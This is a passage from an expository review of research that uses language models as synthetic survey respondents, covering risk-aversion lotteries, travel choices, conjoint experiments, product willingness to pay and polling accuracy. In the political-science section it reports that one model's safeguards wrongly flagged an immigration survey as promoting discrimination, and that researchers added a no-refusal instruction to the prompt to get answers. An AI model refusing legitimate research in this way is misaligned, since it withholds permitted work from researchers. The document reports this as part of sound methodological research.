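For example, one of the Sydney gambles paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, an average of 10.25. By the formula, someone with the average Sydney value of r would find this gamble as good as a sure 7.3. The equivalent sure amount is 5.6 for o1-mini's average r and 1.7 for GPT-4o's. The survey offered sure amounts of 8, 6 and 4 as alternatives to the gamble. Someone with the average Sydney value would therefore take the sure 8 but prefer the gamble to 6 or 4, while a respondent with GPT-4o's value would take the sure amount all three times.

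GPT-4o was more risk-averse than people in every city, with values two to just over three times the human ones. Song and colleagues describe both models as more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than people in Hong Kong. o1-mini was closer than GPT-4o to the human value in every city, although the two models were almost the same in Dhaka.

GPT-4o ranked the four cities by risk aversion in the same order as the human data, from Hong Kong down to Nanjing, and o1-mini did not. Sydney and Hong Kong can be compared most directly because their lotteries differed only in that the Hong Kong payoffs were 100 times larger, which doesn't affect choices under this formula. People in Hong Kong were more cautious than people in Sydney, a difference that GPT-4o reproduced and o1-mini reversed. o1-mini would therefore be the better choice for estimating the level of risk aversion,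 and GPT-4o for finding out which of these two cities was more cautious.

The simulated values of r had a similar bell-shaped distribution in each city, while the human distributions varied in shape and sometimes had almost two peaks. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the models apply a generic attitude to risk. They suspect that o1-mini did poorly in Dhaka because the sample there was so uniform. All the respondents were male taxi drivers without a degree. But the persona didn't include occupation, so the models lacked the one fact that distinguished this group.

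Two details of the method make the size of the gap uncertain. The prompt told the model to compare the options' expected values and to weigh the expected income against the risks, and either instruction could have influenced its choices. Song and colleagues also asked each question three times and kept the majority answer, which makes the simulated choices more consistent. If a model picks an option 70% of the time, the majority of three runs will pick it 78% of the time. Such changes matter less for a value of time, because it is a ratio of two coefficients. But r is not such a ratio, and the method that Song and colleagues describe has no separate term for noise, so some of the difference in consistency can affect the estimate of r.

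### Prompts in Chinese

Most of the Hong Kong and Nanjing respondents had answered in Chinese. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation for these cities with a Chinese translation of the prompt, but this made the results worse.

| | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
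| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

All four results moved further from the human value, but three of the changes were small. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4o in Nanjing, where the error rose from 0.23 to 0.82. Chinese instructions also didn't make the models more cautious in general, since o1-mini became less cautious in Hong Kong. Song and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English text understand Chinese cultural cues less well. This explanation is plausible but untested, and a translated instruction can also differ slightly in meaning from the original. Using the respondents' own language does not guarantee a better simulation, so a researcher has to check the simulation against local answers.

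The way a question is asked can matter as much as the language it is asked in. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people, and across languages, on choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The blog post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* tests four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 28 pairs of gambles. The models often chose the safer gamble, which had a modest payoff, but when asked to price each gamble in separate sessions, they often gave the riskier one the higher price.

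The models in that experiment would look cautious if a researcher judged them by their choices and adventurous if the researcher used prices. Psychologists found the same inconsistency in people in the 1970s, so it isn't in itself a sign of misalignment. But it means a model can only be compared with people who answered the same kind of question, and a match on lottery choices may not carry over to prices.

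### Predicting the choice and reproducing the trade-off

The earliest travel studies only tried to predict which means of transport a person would choose. *Large Language Models for Travel Behavior Prediction* (2023) reported that language models could do this about as well as multinomial logit, random forests and neural networks. In a 2024 working paper, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Travel Behavior?*, Liu, Li and Yin compared the choices of models and people in more detail and found that the share of travellers choosing each mode differed between the two. They then used people's answers to a stated-preference survey to infer personas describing what each traveller cared about. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these personas brought the simulated choices much closer to the human ones. *Aligning LLM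 with Humans for Travel Choices* later developed the approach using Swissmetro, a survey about a proposed high-speed rail system in Switzerland.

*Can large language models mimic airline passenger preferences?* (Voltes-Dorta and Suau-Sanchez, 2025) compares models with passengers' stated preferences. Airlines set fares by how much passengers will pay for a direct flight or a better departure time, so they need to know those amounts as well as which flight a passenger will pick.

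A model can predict choices well and still have the wrong trade-off between time and money. Suppose that in every question of a survey, a $1 toll saves half an hour, and everyone pays it because they value an hour at more than $2. A model that puts the value of an hour at $5 and one that puts it at $50 would both predict these choices perfectly. If the operator raised the toll to $10, the first model would predict that nobody pays and the second that everybody does. Accuracy on existing choices is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will predict people's responses to a new price, which are usually what planners want to know.

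A model can also look like a weak predictor of individual choices even though it has exactly the right value of time and is the right tool for valuing a road. In the earlier example of the free road and the toll road, someone who knew the traveller's exact coefficients could predict the choice at a $3 toll only 55% of the time, because the choice also depends on things that nobody has measured.

Recent results on mode choice illustrate how a prediction can succeed without much information about trade-offs. In *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling*, Ahmadi, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked 92 students at McGill University in Montreal how they would commute in five kinds of weather, and collected 454 choices among five modes. They tested nine open models of up to 35 billion parameters. The best zero-shot result from text alone was 69.9% correct, compared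 with 69.6% for a random forest trained on the survey. With 454 choices, chance can move the accuracy by about 4 points, and the 69.9% is the best of many combinations of model and prompt, so the language models are at best about equal to the random forest.

Information about how the student usually travelled in each season helped the models most consistently. These habits are useful for prediction because most people who cycle in autumn will cycle on the next dry day. But a model can rely on them without accounting for how much extra time or money would make the student change. Models also generally did better when Ahmadi and colleagues asked them to predict as an expert than when they asked them to answer as the student. A planner who only needs predictions can use the expert version, but anyone who wants a simulated respondent has to use the weaker student version or accept answers from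 an outside observer.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein, 2026) reports results on both kinds of test for a more recent model, GPT-5.4. The model and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, length of life and working conditions, and were asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

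That result doesn't require much insight into individuals, because a model that always picks the more popular story agrees with people more often than they agree with one another. The model's valuations of several features were also similar to those from the human answers. This is better evidence on this question than the prediction result, because to get the valuations right, a model has to respond to the features in roughly the right proportions across many pairs, not just pick the more popular story in one. The finding covers several features and one population, so it doesn't show that the same model would value an hour in traffic correctly.

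Liu and colleagues' review of this research lists three ways language models differ from people: they have different preferences, respond less to context, and use different decision rules. A model can match people's value of time and still differ in its decision rule. Some drivers never pay tolls on principle, and others always take the fastest road. Neither group trades time against money, but a logit model fitted to their combined choices will still produce a value of time. A language model could arrive at the same figure by weighing time against money for every option. It would then respond to a small change in the toll, which most of those drivers would ignore.

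### What people choose on paper and on the road

All these human figures come from stated preferences, which are choices between hypothetical options. People in a survey don't have to pay the toll or sit through the delay, so their answers are an imperfect guide to what they would do. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own data. The students gave coherent answers, with less cycling and more public transport as the weather got worse, but nobody checked how they actually travelled in snow.

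The benchmark for GPT-4o has the same problem. Yan and colleagues note that the values from the 2001 study are lower than most estimates, including the one the US Department of Transportation recommends, and suggest that the experiment's design may be the reason. A model could therefore match the 2001 survey and still undervalue real drivers' time. Another model might be closer to real behaviour but look misaligned because its answers differ from the survey's.

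Observed behaviour would in principle be a better standard than survey answers, but it is often less informative about trade-offs. Tolls tend to be highest when a fast lane saves the most time, so it is hard to separate the effects of price and time. Some conditions occur too rarely to show how people respond to them, and an option that doesn't exist yet has no users to observe. Planners use stated-preference surveys for these cases because they can set the prices, times and weather themselves, but these are also the cases with the fewest real choices to check a simulated answer against.

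## Conjoint experiments on products and policies

Most products and policies have several features, and manufacturers and governments want to know how much each one matters to people. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between options that differ in several features, which the researcher varies at random. Market researchers have used the method since the 1970s. Many political scientists took it up after Jens Hainmueller and two colleagues published a statistical framework for it in 2014.

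### A small example

Suppose a firm sells laptops with 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory, for $1,000 or $1,200. Respondents see pairs of laptops whose memory and price are set at random, and pick one from each pair. The table gives invented figures for how often people pick each laptop when it appears.

| | $1,000 | $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 65% | 55% |
| 8 GB | 55% | 25% |

Doubling the memory makes people pick a $1,000 laptop 10 points more often and a $1,200 laptop 30 points more often. The average of the two, 20 points, is the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of memory. An AMCE is the change in how often people choose an option when one of its features changes, averaged over everything else in the question:

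AMCE(a₁, a₀) = Σ_b [ P(chosen | a₁, b) − P(chosen | a₀, b) ] · w(b)

Here a₁ and a₀ are two levels of a feature, such as 16 and 8 gigabytes. Each b is one combination of all the other features in the question, including those of the rival laptop, and w(b) is how often that combination occurs. The price has an AMCE of −20 points.

An AMCE doesn't require a choice model, but it depends on which options the researcher shows. If the firm showed the $1,000 price more often, the average would give more weight to the 10-point effect. To get willingness to pay, researchers fit a choice model and divide the feature's coefficient by the price coefficient, as they do for travel time.

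Like the coefficients of a choice model, AMCEs are larger when people choose more consistently. In the example, people like the two middle laptops equally. Suppose a language model has the same preferences but always chooses the better laptop in a pair, and chooses each equally often when they are equally good. Its AMCEs would be 37.5 points for memory and −37.5 for price. Their signs and the balance between memory and price would match people's, but both effects would be almost twice as large.

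### Six political science studies

In September 2026, Hung and colleagues reported how well language models reproduce six published conjoint studies. The topics were climate migrants, global climate agreements, immigration, housing, the sex of election candidates, and women in politics. Some studies covered several countries, offices or groups of respondents, so there were 13 set-ups in total.

Each human respondent had one synthetic counterpart, with the same demographic description and the same pairs of options. In one example, the model answers as a 35-year-old, college-educated centrist from California and chooses which of two restaurant workers the United States should admit. One is from Mexico and speaks basic English, and the other is from China and speaks it fluently. Each is described by nine features. The prompt is zero-shot and includes an instruction not to refuse, because one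 model's safeguards had wrongly flagged the immigration survey as an attempt to promote discrimination. With this prompt, the models gave a usable choice at least 97% of the time in every run.

Hung and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3. They chose models that an ordinary research group could afford, and dropped the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro from their plan. The results therefore apply to cheap models from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

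| Level of comparison | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each feature among the chosen options | Small distance and high correlation | Passed in all 13 set-ups by all five models |
| Complete chosen options | Distance no larger than chance would produce | Failed in 73% of runs |
| Individual choices | Score above 0.7 | Never passed |
| Direction of effects | Same sign for over 70% of them | Usually passed or nearly passed |
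| Size of effects | Over 70% inside the human 95% confidence intervals | Rarely passed |

The success in the first row means little because that test was easy. The failure on individual choices, where the score is roughly the proportion the model gets right, is more informative. But the cut-off of 0.7 makes no allowance for people who would choose differently if they saw the same pair again.

The comparison of complete options tests whether a model combines features as people do. In the laptop example, a model that picked the four laptops 70%, 50%, 50% and 30% of the time would have the right AMCEs but miss people's particular dislike of an expensive laptop with little memory. The test often can't detect such differences, because most combinations of features came up only a few times in 12 of the 13 set-ups. The exception was the study of climate agreements, where each combination came up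 about 12 times on average. All five models failed the test in that study. All five passed in the study of climate migrants, but perhaps only because the data were sparse.

The requirement for effect sizes was fairly lenient. If researchers repeated a study with a new human sample of the same size, about 83% of the new estimates would fall inside the original 95% confidence intervals. The share for the models' estimates rarely reached 70%. Their typical error was also often above 5 percentage points, the median effect size in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. An error that large can make an unimportant feature appear to have a typical effect.

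In the study of climate agreements, the models' effects had the right signs and correlated strongly with the human ones, but their sizes were far off. A respondent who shared people's preferences but chose more consistently would produce this pattern, like the model in the laptop example. Greater consistency alone would make all the effects wrong by a similar factor, which a small human sample might be enough to correct. But it alone can't explain the results of the study of candidates' sex and the American part of the study of climate migrants, where the models reproduced even the relative sizes of the effects poorly. Effects within subgroups were less accurate still. In some subgroup analyses of the housing study, the median correlation with the human effects was negative, perhaps partly because the original data didn't record which options had appeared together.

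Hung and colleagues also measured how much the results depended on the researcher's settings. For each effect, they calculated

R = τ / SE

where τ is how much the estimate varies between settings, beyond what sampling error explains, and SE is the typical sampling error. When R is above 1, the choice of setting matters more than chance does. Many effects exceeded 1 when the model changed, some by a wide margin. Changing the temperature between 0, 0.5 and 1 usually mattered much less, although the estimates of R for temperature were often too uncertain to rule out a value above 1. A researcher who wants to check a synthetic conjoint study should therefore repeat it with other models, since repeating it at other temperatures would probably make the results look more robust than they are. No model was consistently the best.

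The six studies are well known, so the models may have read about their findings in training. Hung and colleagues argue that this makes the scores an upper bound, because remembering the human results should bring a model's answers closer to them. This is a good reason to expect the same models to do worse on a new experiment, but it doesn't limit what better models can do. The argument is also weaker for effect sizes than for signs. A model that remembers that Americans prefer skilled immigrants might choose the skilled one in every pair, which would get the sign right but make the effect too large. Hung and colleagues suggest that researchers could avoid the problem by running the synthetic version of a new study before the human results become public.

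### Willingness to pay for toothpaste and laptops

Firms often want a dollar value for each product feature. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) estimated such values from the choices of several OpenAI models, starting in March 2023 with text-davinci-003, which is now long outdated. That model's choices implied a value of $3.40 for fluoride in toothpaste, close to the $3.27 from a 2020 human survey. They implied a value of $0.91 for removing aluminium from deodorant, less than half the human figure of $1.97.

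Later experiments did not reproduce the close match on fluoride. When Brand and colleagues repeated the toothpaste experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the value of fluoride rose to $4.42, and then to $4.95 when the prompt no longer stated the customer's income. In the main study, which added flavours and more combinations of brands, the model's value was $8.20, while a new human sample gave $2.60. Brand and colleagues think the longer descriptions changed the model's preferences but not people's. A firm that used a model to test a product with three features and then with five could therefore get very different values for the same feature.

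The main study surveyed five samples of about 300 Americans in April 2024. Each person made 12 choices between two toothpastes, two laptops or two tablets, and could also choose neither. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered similar questions dozens of times between April and July 2024, covering every combination of features.

The model did fairly well on established laptop features, with values for memory and storage that were 64% to 90% of the human ones. But its answers favored Microsoft's Surface over Apple's MacBook, which people preferred. Its answers also favored the 13-inch screen over the 15-inch one, unlike people's. On tablets, its values for memory, storage and screen size were 70% to 312% higher than the human ones.

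Firms most need help with new features, because they have no sales data for them. Brand and colleagues tested pancake- and cucumber-flavoured toothpaste and a laptop with a built-in projector. People disliked both flavours, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers implied a willingness to pay extra for them. Its answers also put the value of the projector at $1,074, about three times as much as people's did.

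These dollar figures are imprecise because some are extrapolated beyond the price differences that respondents saw. The laptops cost between $1,000 and $1,400, so no respondent had to choose between a projector and saving $1,074. That figure is extrapolated from the price coefficient and probably means that the model chose the projector at almost any price on offer. The human values for fluoride are also extrapolated, because the toothpaste prices differed by at most $2. A wrong sign is therefore stronger evidence of misalignment than an error of a few dollars.

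Newer models had different errors. With no human data in the prompt, GPT-4o, from 2024, valued the projector at about $333, close to the human figure. On the laptop questions, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, valued the MacBook far more than people did, and a small Llama 3 model undervalued most features.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also exaggerated the differences between income groups. Real people earning under $50,000 valued a gigabyte of memory at $17.80, and those earning over $150,000 valued it at $19.40, compared with −$4.40 and $99.60 in the model's answers. Simulated low-income customers declined to buy a laptop 95% of the time, compared with 49% of the time for real ones. Higher prices made the richest simulated customers more likely to buy, so it makes little sense to express their preferences in dollars. GPT-4o instead understated the effect of income on the value of travel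 time, which rose too slowly with wages.

### What fine-tuning on human choices repaired

Firms often have old surveys of similar products. Brand and colleagues used their own survey data for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen data. They turned about 3,600 human choices between ordinary toothpastes into prompts with answers, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on them, and then asked it about toothpastes that included the new flavours. They did the same with laptops, testing the fine-tuned model on laptops with the projector.

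| Feature | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoride | $2.90 | $9.30 | Close to people |
| Cucumber flavour | Negative | Positive | Negative, within 30% of people |
| Pancake flavour | About −$7.00 | Positive | −$2.40 |
| MacBook rather than Surface | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Larger laptop screen | Positive | Negative | No improvement |
| Projector | About a third of the model's value | $1,074 | Close to people |

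The results for the two flavours and the projector are the most impressive, because the training data did not mention them. The model seems to have learned something general about these customers from the human choices, such as their dislike of unusual toothpaste. A firm using the fine-tuned model would have known not to launch the pancake flavour, although it would have underestimated how much people disliked it. But the failure on screen size shows that the model can still be wrong about a feature after fine-tuning on data that includes it.

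The improvement from training on laptops did not carry over to tablets. When Brand and colleagues asked the laptop-trained model about tablets, its values for brand, memory and storage moved further from the human ones. Its value for screen size moved closer but became negative. They suggest that the different ranges may have caused these errors, since the tablets had 4 or 8 gigabytes of memory and the laptops had 8, 16 or 32. Before the laptop training, the model had also been least accurate on tablets.

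Fine-tuning did not teach the model how customer groups differ either, even when the training data included each person's income and gender. Women would pay $249 more for a MacBook than for a Surface, and men would pay $50 less. The fine-tuned model's figures were $57 and $45. Its answers had moved closer to the average customer's, which would not help a firm decide whom to advertise to.

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Brand and colleagues described the models' estimates as realistic and comparable to human ones. In April 2026, they revised the abstract to say that the estimates are often inaccurate and sometimes have the wrong sign. They now recommend language models only as a supplement to human studies, and say fine-tuning is most reliable with earlier data from the same category and population. *Large Language Models for Market Research*, which proposes pooling real and synthetic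 choices, also warns of biases when one kind of data replaces the other.

### When synthetic answers vary too much

Most evidence so far suggests that language models give answers that are too uniform, but *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, May 2026) found the opposite. The study compared models with people on 78 tasks from 29 real design tests, in which 2,073 participants had chosen between versions of app screens, illustrations, texts and other designs. The designs did not vary feature by feature, as they would in a conjoint experiment, so the tests can't show how much any single feature matters.

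The main simulation used GPT-4.1, from April 2025, which was given the same images as the participants. Its distribution of choices differed significantly from the human one in 44% of tasks. Each study had only about 70 participants on average, so smaller differences could easily have gone unnoticed in the other 56%. The design the model chose most often was also the one people chose most often in 53% of tasks. GPT-5.2, a newer reasoning model, did slightly better. Its distribution differed significantly in 38% of tasks and its top choice matched people's in 65%, but with 78 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

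Kuric and colleagues measured variety with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

where pₖ is the share of respondents who choose design k, and K is the number of designs. It is 1 when all the designs are equally popular and 0 when everyone chooses the same one. The average was 0.93 for the model and 0.86 for people. With two designs, these values correspond to splits of about 65/35 and 72/28. A designer using the simulation would therefore tend to think the designs were more evenly matched than they were.

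This happened because the prompt described the whole audience and the model wrote the answers of 20 respondents at a time. When Kuric and colleagues instead gave the model one persona per prompt, as most studies using silicon samples do, the average entropy fell to 0.28, which corresponds to a 95/5 split. The distribution then differed significantly from the human one in 91% of tasks.

So the same model can be too uniform or too varied, depending on whether it answers as one person or as a group. A model answering for 20 people at once can use the answers it has already written to make the next one different. This would explain why lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 left the entropy at about 0.94. Removing details about the audience also made little difference. The distribution differed significantly in 46% of tasks, almost the same as before.

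Asking for a group of answers gave much more accurate shares than asking one persona at a time, but the extra variety doesn't reflect which people prefer which design. In Robinson's experiments, generating ten respondents together also made the correlations between their answers less realistic. This might be acceptable to a researcher who needs only the overall shares, but not to one who wants to study individuals or segments.

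The models' explanations for their choices were often of little use. Some cited the visibility of buttons that were identical in every design, or a design's familiarity from other websites. Some human participants openly disliked all the options, but none of the models' responses expressed this. Kuric and colleagues work for UXtweak, whose platform ran the human tests, so they have a commercial interest in finding that designers still need human participants.

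### Twins built from customers' posts

Digital twins usually require a long survey or interview. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (April 2026) built them from what customers had already written online. They collected up to 1,000 posts and comments from each of the 200 most active users of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. When a twin chooses between two monitors, software searches that user's posts for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If it finds none, it uses the user's recent posts.

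To test the twins, Xuan and colleagues found 163 posts in which a user had compared two versions of one feature, such as two types of screen panel, and said which was better. Each twin saw only what its user had written before that post. Xuan and colleagues report that the twins predicted the stated preference with 87.73% accuracy, but they also report 149 correct answers, which would be 91.4%, so one of the figures must be wrong.

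Either figure is well above the 50% expected from random guessing, but always choosing the version that most users prefer would be a harder baseline to beat. The twins picked up some unusual preferences, such as one user's view that 4K resolution is overrated. But people who write comparisons of monitors tend to have strong opinions and may have expressed the same ones in earlier posts, while most customers leave much less evidence of what they want.

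The 200 twins, run on GPT-5.1 from late 2025, then took part in a conjoint experiment in which each made 16 choices between monitors that differed in five features. Panel type accounted for 33% of the total importance of the features and resolution for 29%, while screen shape hardly mattered. The twins preferred 4K screens to the sharper 8K ones, which Xuan and colleagues attribute to a lack of 8K content and the powerful hardware that 8K requires.

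These results are plausible, but nobody asked the 200 users to make the same choices, as Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. The 163 comparisons can't substitute for those answers. Knowing that someone prefers an OLED panel and a larger screen doesn't show which they would give up to get the other, and a conjoint experiment is meant to measure that trade-off. The monitors also had no stated prices, so a manufacturer couldn't calculate willingness to pay from the twins' choices, and the twins may have avoided 8K because they assumed it would cost more. Finally, the most active members of a monitor forum are unlikely to want the same things as ordinary buyers.

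## What the model has and has not learned from text

In pretraining, a language model learns about people from text, which overrepresents those who write the most. The most active members of a monitor forum, for example, write far more about monitors than ordinary buyers do. This imbalance probably causes some of the errors of simulated respondents. It is hard to be certain, because almost every test so far has used assistants that had already been through post-training, which may have caused part of the error.

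### What text contains about a population

A model can learn a lot about public opinion from text. Published polls give the percentage of people who hold a view, often by party, age and sex. Journalists and historians describe what groups of people believe, and people argue for their own views in columns and forum posts.

However, people seldom mention their age, income or education when they write, as Shor, Kennedy and Austin point out in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026). A model can therefore rarely learn what poorer or older people think from what they wrote, and has to rely on descriptions of those groups. Such descriptions are probably best for party supporters, whose views pollsters and journalists report constantly. Shor and colleagues had 18 models answer 30 policy questions as respondents to a 2021 survey of over 17,000 Americans. The models relied heavily on each respondent's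 party, and there was much less evidence that they used the other facts about the respondent accurately. They also did substantially worse for less common kinds of people, such as Black Republicans.

People write most about what they care about, so text gives a poor idea of how many people have no real opinion. Suppose 20% of the public feel strongly about a zoning law, the other 80% hardly think about it, and the first group write ten times as much per person. The 20% would then produce 71% of the text. A model could predict writing about zoning perfectly and still greatly underestimate how many people don't care.

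People write even less about their habits and small trade-offs. Few drivers record why they took the free road, or how much cheaper the toll road would have to be for them to take it. A model can learn from text that people dislike tolls and delays, but its training data probably doesn't include how much drivers on a particular road would pay to save a minute.

### Familiar and new questions

If published polls are an important source, models should do best on questions that pollsters ask often. Verasight, which sells surveys of its own human panel, tested this in the strongest synthetic poll it could build, published in June 2026. It drew 1,000 adult citizens from census data and used statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each citizen's party, ideology, 2024 vote, financial situation and main source of news. GPT-5.4 received these profiles and gave a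 probability for every answer to 16 questions. The human figures for comparison came from the same interviews, which should have helped the synthetic poll.

The table shows nine of the questions. Its last column gives the smallest share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human ones. This share is calculated from the average error and the number of options.

| Question | Options | Average error per option | Answers that would have to change |
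|---|---|---|---|
| Party preference for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Approval of President Trump | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Cost of the military operation in Iran | 3 | 4.6 points | 7% |
| Tariffs | 5 | 5.3 points | 13% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 points | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Voting for a new third party | 5 | 10.1 points | 25% |
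| Taxes and spending in the federal budget | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

On the first two questions, the synthetic poll was about as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people. The researchers set that standard by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people at random from their own interviews and measuring how far each draw was from the full results. On the Venezuela question, almost a third of the simulated answers would have to change to match the full results.

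Verasight notes that pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump for models to learn from, while the strike in Venezuela happened after GPT-5.4's training. But Verasight also reports that party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in presidential approval, so a model that has learned only how partisans feel about Trump would do well on that question. It is hard to tell whether published polls or partisanship explains a model's accuracy, because the most polled questions are often the most partisan ones.

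The middle of the table suggests that neither is enough alone. The operation in Iran was recent, but the error was fairly small, perhaps because people's views of it followed their party. Deportation is a familiar and very partisan subject, yet the error was twice as large. The question was about deporting everyone, regardless of how long they had lived in the country or whether they had committed another crime. A model may be able to predict which side people are on but not how many of them would support deportation on those terms.

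The researchers also had to give GPT-5.4 some information about weak opinions. In the prompt, they said that 2 to 5% of people answer "don't know" about presidential approval, but 18 to 35% do on subjects such as statehood for Washington, D.C. The synthetic poll in Verasight's first study, which had no such guidance, produced almost no "don't know" answers to a new question about zoning and put the wrong side ahead.

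Simulated answers were even less accurate on less political subjects. In its third study, Verasight used GPT-5.2 to simulate answers to 52 questions, mostly on subjects such as health care, education and technology. The average error was 14.5 percentage points per option. With about six options per question, more than 40% of the simulated answers to a typical question would have to change to match people's answers.

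Adding more agents barely reduced the error in the June experiments, and newer models did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.4 was about as accurate as its smaller version, and combining GPT with Claude made no difference overall, which suggests that the two models make similar mistakes. In the September 2025 experiments, Verasight found that the version of GPT-5 given the most information was the best of four set-ups at predicting party preference for Congress, coming within one point, but the worst at predicting Trump's approval. Some of these comparisons changed the prompt along with the model, so they don't show the effect of the model alone, but a client still could not have known in advance which version to trust.

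Missing news is also hard to add afterwards. In the June experiments, adding a briefing on current news to the prompt made accuracy worse on most questions. The agents treated the briefing and its estimate of national opinion as instructions, so their answers became more alike. This is one reason to test recent subjects separately, as Smith and colleagues at Pew did with topical questions.

Some of the error came from the profiles rather than from GPT-5.4. The profiles' estimated traits missed the true shares by about 3.6 points on average. Verasight subtracts this from the average error of 6.6 points and attributes the remaining 3.0 points to the language model. The subtraction is too simple, because errors in the profiles and in the answers can cancel or reinforce each other. The researchers also weighted the finished sample to correct its political make-up, and a slightly wrong share of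 Republicans could hardly explain most of the error on how much people had heard about Venezuela.

### Populations and languages

Text also covers some populations much better than others. *Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT models with those of people around the world. The models' answers were most like those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the less the models' answers resembled its people's answers, with a correlation of −0.70.

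Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in the same year with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international surveys. By default, their model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking for a particular country's view moved the answers towards opinion there but sometimes reproduced stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring the answers closer to the opinions of people who speak that language, just as Chinese prompts did not help with lottery choices in Hong Kong and Nanjing.

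These results are dated, and many describe the models' default answers. A model that gives American answers by default could still answer as a Singaporean would when prompted to. Lam and colleagues tested this more directly in 2026 by giving GPT-5.4 detailed Singaporean personas. They found errors, and suggest that one reason is that the training data contains little about Singapore.

Their results offer some support for this. The largest error, relative to the spread of human answers, was on whether immigration gives asylum to people persecuted elsewhere. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), real Singaporeans averaged 0.52. The model averaged 1.76 when it answered each block of questions separately and 1.30 when it received the whole questionnaire. Singapore does not accept refugees, so most of its residents have good reason to disagree. The model's answers would fit countries where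 asylum is a normal part of the immigration debate.

The model came closest to the human level of disagreement on homosexuality, where the standard deviation of its answers was 70% of the human one, the highest for any of the 27 questions. Lam and colleagues think it identified the issue as Singapore's main moral controversy. That would fit the idea that models learn about disagreement from public arguments. But people also argue publicly about Singapore's death penalty, and there the model's standard deviation was only 21% of the human one.

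Lam and colleagues describe another 2026 study of Singapore, by Tan and colleagues, which compared groups within the country. The simulation was more accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44. This could also be because English-language text probably includes less about Malay Singaporeans than about Chinese ones. But some groups are harder to predict because their members disagree more.

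Neither study shows that GPT-5.4 or any other model does worse in Singapore than elsewhere, because neither has a comparison country. Simulated Americans are also nearly unanimous on questions that divide real Americans. A proper test would use the same model, prompt and questions in several countries and check whether the errors are larger for those with less training text. The World Values Survey already has human data from more than 120 societies. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses nationally representative Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories to compare models with public opinion on religion and social attitudes.

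There is also evidence against poor coverage of some groups as a general explanation. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey on the arts. The models answered for each persona whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music. The study found that a bias toward WEIRD respondents did not explain the individual errors well. If poor coverage were the main problem, the errors should have been clearly smaller for those respondents.

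### Descriptions of people and records of what they do

Writing about a group may also give a misleading impression of how its members behave. In the music survey, the simulated respondents liked more kinds of music than real people do. Their tastes also depended on social class in outdated ways, even though the prompt gave the year as 2012, and the models caricatured the differences in taste between men and women and between racial groups. Two plausible reasons are that people write mostly about music they enjoy, and that old ideas about who listens to opera remain in print long after audiences change.

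Ryan Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with decisions in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024). They compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of human choices between gambles. Their standard for rationality was expected value theory, in which a person chooses the option with the highest average payoff:

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

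Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and xᵢ is the amount it pays. For example, a 60% chance of $100 has an expected value of $60, so the theory predicts that everyone will prefer it to a guaranteed $50. But many people take the $50. The models' answers were closer to the theory than people's choices were, both when the models answered as people and when they predicted what people would do.

The same study found that models and people agreed closely when interpreting other people's choices. People tend to assume that others have sensible reasons for what they do. So the models seem to have learned how people expect one another to behave, which would make sense if they had learned more from explanations and stories than from records of actual choices.

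Peng and colleagues found a related problem, hyper-rationality, in digital twins. But in the lottery choices from four cities, GPT-4o was so risk-averse that its choices were further from expected value than people's were. Researchers therefore can't correct simulated choices by assuming that they are always too rational.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) considers using models in place of users in A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different people. Training a model on ordinary usage logs would help it imitate what users usually do. But if everyone in the logs saw the same version, the model would have little chance to learn how a change affects users' behaviour.

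### Remembering a result and simulating people

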